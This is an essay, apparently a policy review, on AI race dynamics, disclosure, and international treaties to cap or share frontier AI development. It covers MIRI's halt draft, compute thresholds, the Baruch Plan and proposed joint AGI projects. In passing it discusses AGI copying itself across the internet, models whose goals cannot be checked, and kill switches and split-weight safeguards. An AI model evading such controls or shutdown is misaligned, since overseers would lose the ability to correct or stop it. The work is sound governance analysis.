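| Enmity (e) and range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
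|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but nobody can choose it now, because AI developers constantly test their own models. Neither private nor public knowledge is safer than the other in every row. Public knowledge is safer in the third row, where losing matters less to the teams and a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. In the other rows, it is no safer than private knowledge, or is more dangerous.

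The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival discloses, and they cannot make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement. Their result is a reason not to announce progress during a hostile race that no agreement restrains.

It also seems to contradict Gan, since equality between labs ends the race in Gan's model but produces the most reckless race in this one. The results differ because Gan's labs share every further step once they are equal, whereas a team in this model can still win by cutting its safety level.

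### What a lead is good for

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) applied similar reasoning to research findings and source code. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making an AGI safe takes six months of extra work. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. Similarly, a developer without much of a lead could not use a safety method that made its AGI run a hundred times slower without falling behind. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

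This is a good argument for giving a careful developer a long lead, but a much weaker one for giving such a lead to whoever happens to be in front. A lead gives a developer time to be cautious, but the developer may instead use that time, as Kokotajlo predicts, to build stronger systems before anyone finds out.

Bostrom also doubted Elon Musk's suggestion, made when OpenAI was new, that putting AGI in many hands would keep it under control. Developers who share code may all reproduce the same flaw. More competitors would make a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself, but would also make worldwide coordination harder. Openness could even help a small group take control if computing is plentiful and shared knowledge is one insight short of AGI, because almost anyone might then supply the insight.

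Misuse is hard to prevent by withholding selected research. A developer can keep the code of an autonomous weapon private, but the most important basic research produces general methods that people can use in medicine, surveillance and war.

Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals and governance, since developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but it might intensify the race. He thought publishing science and code would do little harm while AGI was far off, because the information would spread anyway, and that the danger would come when AGI was close. A developer could publish early and stop later, but if it is free to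 stop, its openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of AGI.

When Bostrom wrote this, most leading developers published a great deal. If Kokotajlo is right that there is a good chance of AGI before 2030, the period in which Bostrom considered such openness harmless is ending or already over.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after discovering that it helps people build weapons, but once the company publishes the weights, it can't change or withdraw other people's copies. Krakovna warned that anyone with enough computing power could run the released code of an AGI, and that it would be hard to shut the program down or stop it from copying itself across the internet. She considered papers and data less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them alone.

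The harm depends on what the models can do and how soon open models catch up. *Beyond the Binary* reported that open models trail closed ones by only a few months. A dangerous ability that first appears behind one company's interface may therefore be available for anyone to download within a year, and the company cannot prevent this by keeping its weights private. The delay gives everyone else a few months to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

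Outsiders can measure the gap between open and closed models only against the closed models they know about. If companies keep new capabilities secret for three to nine months, open models trail the best systems by that much more than outsiders measure. The longer gap gives companies more time to study a dangerous ability before it spreads, but the people who need to prepare defences may not know the ability exists.

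Gan's result does not support publishing weights. Weights let rivals use a model but don't show them how its developer trained it, so a lab can publish weights every few months, keep its next discovery private, and still race.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A developer considering a halt cares more about whether its rival will halt too than about the rival's methods. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model this decision as a game between two firms. Each firm develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may wipe out both. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

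Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, the danger of one more step outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well.

Now suppose the news takes time to arrive. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster while its rival keeps advancing. If the news is slow enough, a firm gains nothing by stopping first. Racing forever is then self-enforcing, although it makes a disaster certain.

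Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a numerical example. If its unit of time is a year, a disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Its prospects, in years of current profit, are:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
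| Both race until the disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

With these numbers, endless racing is self-enforcing only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. The news can be surprisingly slow and still give a side reason to stop, because the delay is random. Even with a 15-year average, there is about a 6% chance that the rival notices before the disaster. That is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

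This changes when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be an irrational type that never stops, and they measure trust by how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational. They find three zones. With an average delay of two years, their formulas put the boundaries at about 9% and 17%:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
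|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until the disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once, or both race until the disaster |
| Above 17% | They may both stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the middle zone, neither firm will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed day if each expects the other to. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4%. The boundaries are this low because the example assumes such a high risk. A firm that expected a lower risk would need more trust to stop.

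Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make firms less likely to stop. Suppose both firms have agreed to stop on the same day, but either could carry on until it had proof that the other had stopped. If proof takes years to arrive, waiting for it means years of avoidable danger, so a rational firm stops on the agreed day. If proof arrives within months, waiting adds little danger, so each firm waits and neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm risks little by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

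At about 8% trust in the same example, the firms can stop together if the average delay is longer than about 28 months. Between 7 and 28 months, they always race to the end. Below 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first, and stopping becomes possible again. This reversal occurs only when the firms doubt each other. If each is certain that the other is rational, faster news always helps them stop.

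The game assumes that danger ends when development stops, which might not be true of AGI. Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that persists as long as the most advanced technology exists. Whether a firm continues then depends on how fast the danger is growing. Severe danger that is no longer growing does not stop the race, and greater danger can even prolong it, because the firms have less left to lose.

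Real developers can also slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this and treat secrecy as a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. They assume that safety research advances steadily and that there is no danger unless the best deployed model gets ahead of it. A firm that has agreed to keep to the pace of safety research can secretly go at full speed until it deploys the first model built this way. If the delay is nine months, the top of Kokotajlo's range, and safety research advances at half that speed, the firm gains a lead worth four and a half months of full-speed work before its rival finds out and can start racing.

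The delay matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is low, they will not keep to that pace however short the delay, and if it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their internal progress. This would make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium at every delay.

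### What developers should disclose, and to whom

These arguments support different kinds of disclosure:

| What developers disclose | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability findings | Gan, if all labs publish everything at once; Goertzel | Bostrom, when AGI is close |
| Weights and complete code | Goertzel | Kokotajlo; Krakovna; Bostrom, when AGI is close |
| What systems can do, and whether work on them continues | Kokotajlo; Fudenberg and Koh, if the news is fast enough or trust is high | Armstrong and colleagues, if rivals are hostile |
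| Goals, safety reasoning and decisions | Kokotajlo; Bostrom | None of these authors |

The case for publishing weights is the weakest, because the harm can't be undone and a lab can publish its weights without slowing down. The case for publishing findings is elegant, but it requires developers to publish all of their findings, which none has attempted, and publishing only some may mainly help more competitors catch up with the leaders.

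Openness about capabilities and decisions has better support, although the arguments for it differ on who needs the information. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know only whether the other side is doing so, which a trusted evaluator could tell it. Kokotajlo is concerned with oversight, which requires scientists and the public to learn much more. The main objection, from Armstrong and colleagues, applies to teams that can respond to bad news only by taking more risks. Transparency about capabilities is therefore safer alongside an agreement, which gives a developer another option when it learns that a rival is close behind.

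## Treaties that cap or halt frontier development

The strictest proposed agreements would stop all frontier development, whether a developer works openly or in secret. The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has long warned that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles and explained the reasons for each in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the agreement to last until people can build ASI safely, which they think could take decades. It would also halt development before AGI, because AGI might quickly lead to ASI.

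### What the MIRI draft forbids

Members would promise not to build ASI, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which project would produce such a system, so most of the articles restrict steps that might lead to one. Exceeding the limits without permission counts as trying to build ASI, whatever the developer intended.

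An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, that body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The draft measures computing hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its main rules are:

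| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
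| Research toward stronger general AI | Controlled or banned |
| Running models that predate the agreement | Allowed |
| Research on specific applications | Allowed |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that monitors probably could not reliably detect clusters as small as sixteen H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years for 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster would struggle to train a banned model. Members of the agreement would have 120 days to bring larger clusters into declared facilities, where the owners could keep using them.

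A developer who wants to train a model between the two thresholds must show inspectors all the code and data. The inspectors check that the training run uses only methods on an approved list. MIRI expects the list to exclude algorithms invented after the agreement began, so a developer could not use a secret improvement in a monitored run.

The research restrictions cover work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover better AI chips and methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. The technical body would classify this work as either "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Research on drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis could carry on, as long as it did not advance general abilities. The technical body could also let developers of self-driving cars, medical technology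 or safety tests exceed 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

A member may leave with a year's notice but has to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment when it leaves. Other members could respond to a project aimed at ASI with anything from sanctions to military strikes on data centres.

Allowing data centres to stay open gives other states less warning of a breakout, in which a state tries to build the forbidden capability before others can respond. A state that broke away could start training on chips it already had, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if members had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using existing AI.

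### How strict the limits are

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed limit of 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which is very little for a frontier developer.

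According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, and the computing used for the most demanding models had been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of 2026 would be around 500 times the limit.

MIRI concedes that the limit is guesswork, because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train an ASI. Developers can use small training runs to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. These forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI calls the choice of 10^24 a gamble and defends it on grounds of caution, since a limit that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would deprive the world of some useful AI.

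That is a good reason to start low, but it would justify 10^23 just as well. A better argument for 10^24 is that people have already trained dozens of larger models without a catastrophe, and that 10^24 is far enough below the frontier to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

A limit on capabilities would track the danger more closely, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why that may be too late. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control everyone able to run it as well as the few who could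 train it.

The exemption for existing models is therefore the part of the draft most sensitive to delay. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running those models would not obviously do much to speed up the creation of ASI. A year later, Barnett still treated existing systems as safe enough to leave in use. But AI's contribution to AI research is growing. In a study included in Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which people who work on OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Negotiators would have to reassess safety for the models that exist by then, and any models they found able to automate AI research could not stay in unmonitored use.

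### Why a limit on computing leaks

A developer with better algorithms or data can reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP can match one that would have needed 10^24 × g^t FLOP at the start.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that g is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If g is 10, a developer who obeyed the limit for three years could then match a run that used 10^27 FLOP at the start of that period. The largest runs had only recently passed a tenth of that amount.

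Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. The MIRI draft uses an older estimate of 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for recent models, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20 for the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports cases ranging from 2 to 400, with a median around 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

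| Yearly factor (g) | Source | Initial run that 10^24 FLOP matches after three years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches an initial run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 4 × 10^24 | 9.8 |
| 3 | The MIRI draft | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^27 | 2 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast for one year | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 50 | Epoch AI, top of the range | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.2 |

The last column is the more reliable guide. Most of these estimates measure how little computing developers need to reproduce what larger models already do, and nobody had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP for them to reproduce. Some of the savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's abilities for about 3% of the training computing. The MIRI draft leaves large existing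 models in use, so developers could still distill them.

A limit on computing might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that much of the measured gain came from a few methods that save more as training runs grow. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the older network at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the biggest advances of the past needed a lot of computing to develop and test.

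Tenfold a year is probably too fast under a limit, though nobody has measured by how much. The argument extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training runs, which suggests that better data can drive progress without more compute.

The exact rate hardly matters for a halt that may have to last decades. Even at Gundlach's rate, a run at the limit would match an initial run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten years. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after the draft, and at tenfold a year, two years of progress before then would close the whole gap.

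Small clusters also become a problem. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. After three years of tenfold annual progress, that much compute would achieve what took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To offset this, members would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to about a sixtieth of one H100, which would bring ordinary gaming computers under inspection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

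Proponents of restricting research as well as computing worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. One study they cite found that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. A jump like that would give inspectors no time to adjust, and an approach to AI that needs few chips could make limits on computing irrelevant. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need some research restrictions.

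### An earlier treaty that capped only computing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023, drafted with Wasil) proposed a simpler design. Its "Moratorium Threshold" is also 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty would also ban AGI and ASI, however little compute they used. It contains no general ban on research into better algorithms.

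Miotti and Wasil knew that better algorithms would weaken the limit, so they proposed that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to lower it. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, members would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years, to the level where the lightly regulated zone began. Each time, they would have to find smaller clusters and ban models that had been legal the year before. The MIRI draft shows how easily a limit can become outdated, because it uses the same 10^24 FLOP two years later. If algorithms had improved threefold a year in between, that limit would have allowed models that previously required nine times as much computing.

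Their treaty is stricter than the MIRI draft, which lets people keep the models they already have. It forbids members to possess or use any model above the limit. Such a ban might have been practical when few of these models existed, but by mid-2025 there were dozens, many with open weights, and Scher and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop people from using them.

The treaty mostly leaves enforcement for later. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a state would have to agree to stop before it knew how anyone would check on its rivals.

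### More secrecy in the research that remains

A halt treaty would stop companies and states from building frontier AI for themselves in closed projects, and it would apply equally to open projects. Volunteers who published all their code would break the treaty just as a hidden military programme would, and they would be much easier to catch.

Publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research would itself be a violation, because a published method that makes training ten times cheaper weakens the limit everywhere. Researchers doing controlled work would open it to the technical body. Anyone who stumbled on a forbidden shortcut would report it through a secure channel, and the authorities would try to contain it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen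 thought of it. It remains unsettled whether the US Constitution allows this. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which had planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so the two governments could privately collect the methods most useful in a breakout. Each would know that the other had the same methods, which might deter both, but everyone else would have to trust them. Kokotajlo's complaint that too few people check the work of secret AGI projects would apply here too, although there would be much less frontier work to check.

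The treaty would still allow some disclosure. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and their families, and contracts could not forbid anyone from reporting a violation. The technical body could publish its findings if that might reduce the chance of extinction. Negotiators could go further and require developers to publish test results for existing models, since these reveal what a model can do but not how to train it.

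### Power in the hands of two governments

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, with changes taking effect as soon as both agreed. Other members could only make recommendations. Non-member states could not buy AI chips from members without special permission, and would still face the use of force if they tried to build ASI.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a 2025 book that argues for a halt. It shared power more widely, through a fifteen-seat council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with most decisions made by majority vote. Scher and colleagues reduced the council to two members because a small council can act faster and because no agreement would work without both countries.

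They also address the fear that a halt would encourage authoritarian rule, because it would require governments to track researchers and inspect data centres. They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built an ASI that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

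This is a strong reply to someone who prefers the race, but a weaker one to someone who wants a halt under a broader council like the one in MIRI's earlier draft. However, majority voting would let the council order inspections that the United States or China opposed, so either might refuse to join.

### What the world would give up

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt means forgoing useful AI, imposing losses on industry and investors, and giving up the American lead. They reply that existing models would stay available and that work on specific applications would continue. That addresses only part of the loss, because much of the value of recent AI comes from general models that can help with law, programming and biology alike, and the draft would freeze these models. Barnett expects stopping to do more visible damage as economies and armies come to depend on AI.

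The underlying argument for these treaties is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than any government accepts from, say, nuclear power. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks a halt would remove most of the danger has little reason to object to losing several years of progress. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects better AI to cure major diseases within a few years could reasonably oppose a halt.

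Some people who share the fear of ASI raise another objection, that alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, may need frontier models. Stronger models show failures that weaker ones do not, and they could do some of the research. Some supporters of an international agreement would therefore let training continue under close supervision, up to the strongest models that people can still control, and use those models to study alignment.

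Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work. An early AGI might not be able to solve the problem, and one capable enough might be too dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the work of a system whose goals they could not check. Under the draft, researchers could still study existing models, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The exemption for safety evaluations could allow some larger runs.

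Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems. That supports stopping before anyone builds those systems, but it also means researchers could not observe the problems during the halt. In Gan's model, delay makes AI safer only because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Nobody has good evidence on whether theory and the study of existing models can supply that knowledge, or whether most of it has to come from stronger models. If it requires stronger models, a long halt would achieve less than the same number of years of supervised development; otherwise, the halt looks much better.

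### How a halt would end

The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for lifting the limits. The commentary suggests waiting until alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods would work on ASI. It also suggests requiring strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

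Scher and colleagues leave the details open because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they say governments should prepare for a much longer one, which can always be ended early. That may be difficult in practice because both governments must consent to relaxing the limits. A state that had fallen behind, or that preferred the status quo, could prolong the halt indefinitely. The other would have to accept the longer halt or withdraw and surrender its chips.

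Miotti and Wasil proposed an agency that would do its own research on powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy AGI and ASI safely. This settles who decides and who looks for the evidence, but leaves "compelling" undefined. The same agency would also judge the evidence and get to build the system.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. Developers could continue above a computing threshold under strict oversight and would have to pause only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. Development would continue by default, which avoids the problem of ending an open-ended halt. But the auditors would need tests that reveal a dangerous model in time. MIRI wants to stop earlier because it doubts that such tests exist, and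 the same doubt would make it hard for MIRI to say when it was safe to start again.

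## Treaties that replace closed projects with shared or open ones

Governments that want AGI research to continue, but not in secret or under one owner, could put it under joint control or require every project to disclose more. Similar ideas were proposed in the early years of nuclear weapons, but neither was put into practice.

### Baruch's monopoly and Bohr's open world

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most of the important nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the panel wanted the authority to do research itself because an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognize a threat.

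Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, adopted most of this plan and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The authority would own or manage every activity that endangered world security and license the rest, such as small research reactors. Nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. The monopoly would simplify inspection, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was making fuel or bombs.

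The authority would spread its plants around the world. Baruch estimated that a country could have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning the bomb first and discussing how to check compliance afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, describes six months of deadlock. While Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, the United States would not surrender its bombs without controls. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan came to a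 vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even under a different voting rule. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and it was already working on a bomb as fast as it could. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be weak and insincere.

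The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked on the American atomic bomb, thought openness had to come before any system of control. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) recounts that Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but that he and Churchill then agreed to have Bohr investigated, and Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be locked up. Bohr appealed to the American government again in 1948 and made his case in public on 9 June 1950.

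In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) called for a world in which every country's technical projects, including its military preparations, were common knowledge. He wanted the countries that were ahead to offer this openness first, because they had the most valuable information to share. He thought the offer would do some good even if a rival refused, because a government that rejected openness would seem to lack confidence in its own cause.

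The letter set up no institution, inspection procedure or penalty, and no government took up the idea. President Truman had committed the United States to a hydrogen bomb that January, and the Korean War began sixteen days after the date on the letter. Oppenheimer wrote in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and so had wanted to approach it early, while it was still an ally. The letter was first published in Russian decades later, with an introduction by Suvorov (1985), *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

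In a memorandum of March 1945, Bohr warned that if the Allies waited until rival preparations were well advanced, their offer would look like an attempt at coercion. Baruch's plan must have looked that way from Moscow. Anyone who proposes shared control of AGI now faces the same problem, since the United States and China both have advanced developers and each would want the other to give something up first.

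### One project with a majority American vote

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a modern monopoly in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he labels a work in progress. The organization would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global satellite network. He includes a draft treaty in plain English. He expects to be wrong about many of the details but wants the proposal to be specific enough to criticize.

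The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

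| Shareholders | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later members and private investors | 23% | Countries only |

The United States could settle most questions alone. For major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, MacAskill's proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of its eight partners. However, the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if companies bought 22% of the equity and their shares did not count in votes, the American 52% would be two-thirds of what remained, and the United States could make every major decision alone.

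Outside the project, members would stop training frontier models that could automate AI research. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP would need the project's approval, and monitors would check that the model was not becoming able to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice what the largest training runs of 2026 would have used at the recent rate of growth. Existing companies could therefore carry on much as they do now until their training runs reached the limit, and the project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

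Non-members that also stayed below the limit, and did not attack members, would count as in good standing. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with all other non-members.

The project would be much less exclusive than a national project but still closed to outsiders in most other ways. It would hire one or more existing companies to build the AGI and keep the weights under very tight security. Outsiders could query the models that the project chose to offer. The draft treaty requires extensive testing but does not require the project to publish the results.

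MacAskill's main worry about members leaving is that the United States might wait until the AGI was finished and then take over the data centres. He suggests three protections:

- Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States.
- The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.
- If it proves technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

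Splitting the weights protects a model well in storage but less well in operation, because ordinary chips have to work with decrypted weights, and a government in control of the building might copy them at that point. Splitting also doesn't contain the knowledge of how to train another model. If the contractor were an American company, its engineers would have that knowledge, and half of the chips would be on American soil. A switch that worked even if the host government tried to block it would be a better safeguard. MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use it alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the whole project. If others had to agree, the United States might be able to prevent its partners from agreeing in time.

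### An allied project, built up in stages

Some people read the history of the Baruch Plan as a reason to seek less ambitious agreements. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Baruch's proposed authority was never created, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 with much weaker powers. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies on their work.

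*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries first regulate frontier developers at home. An International AI Agency would then agree common standards, check that projects met them and help other countries share the benefits of AI. It would start with light monitoring and might inspect data centres later. The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

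A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found to meet its standards, much as NPT members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks a small group of countries could make this work. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods under comparable controls, whereas many steps in making an AI chip are each done by only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

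Members would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owners. Six companies could supply enough information to start this register. Later chips might contain hardware that reveals their location, or that blocks a large training run until several parties approve it. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, and that excluded countries could resent it as they have resented the NPT. He argues that these countries could at least buy chips again once they met the standards.

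The last part of Belfield's plan is a joint project between the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western AI companies. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model for such proposals. Belfield prefers the American-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter, because AI has far more military value than particle physics. The partners would begin with one pilot training run and commit more money only if it went well. Governments would not ban private frontier projects, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the joint project first, and perhaps only to it, until private developers either joined or fell behind. Older chips would then go to licensed users.

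Belfield's plan would give allies less control than MacAskill's. Belfield thinks the United States would refuse to risk being outvoted, so he expects it to consult its partners and then decide. The partners' influence would come from being able to withdraw, taking their money and parts of the chip supply with them. He would put the computing clusters in the United States, under American security agencies. Outsiders would not see the methods. People in member countries could use the models through an interface run by the project, or through licensed companies that held copies of the weights. Inspectors would watch these companies to stop them from copying the weights or retraining the models for dangerous purposes.

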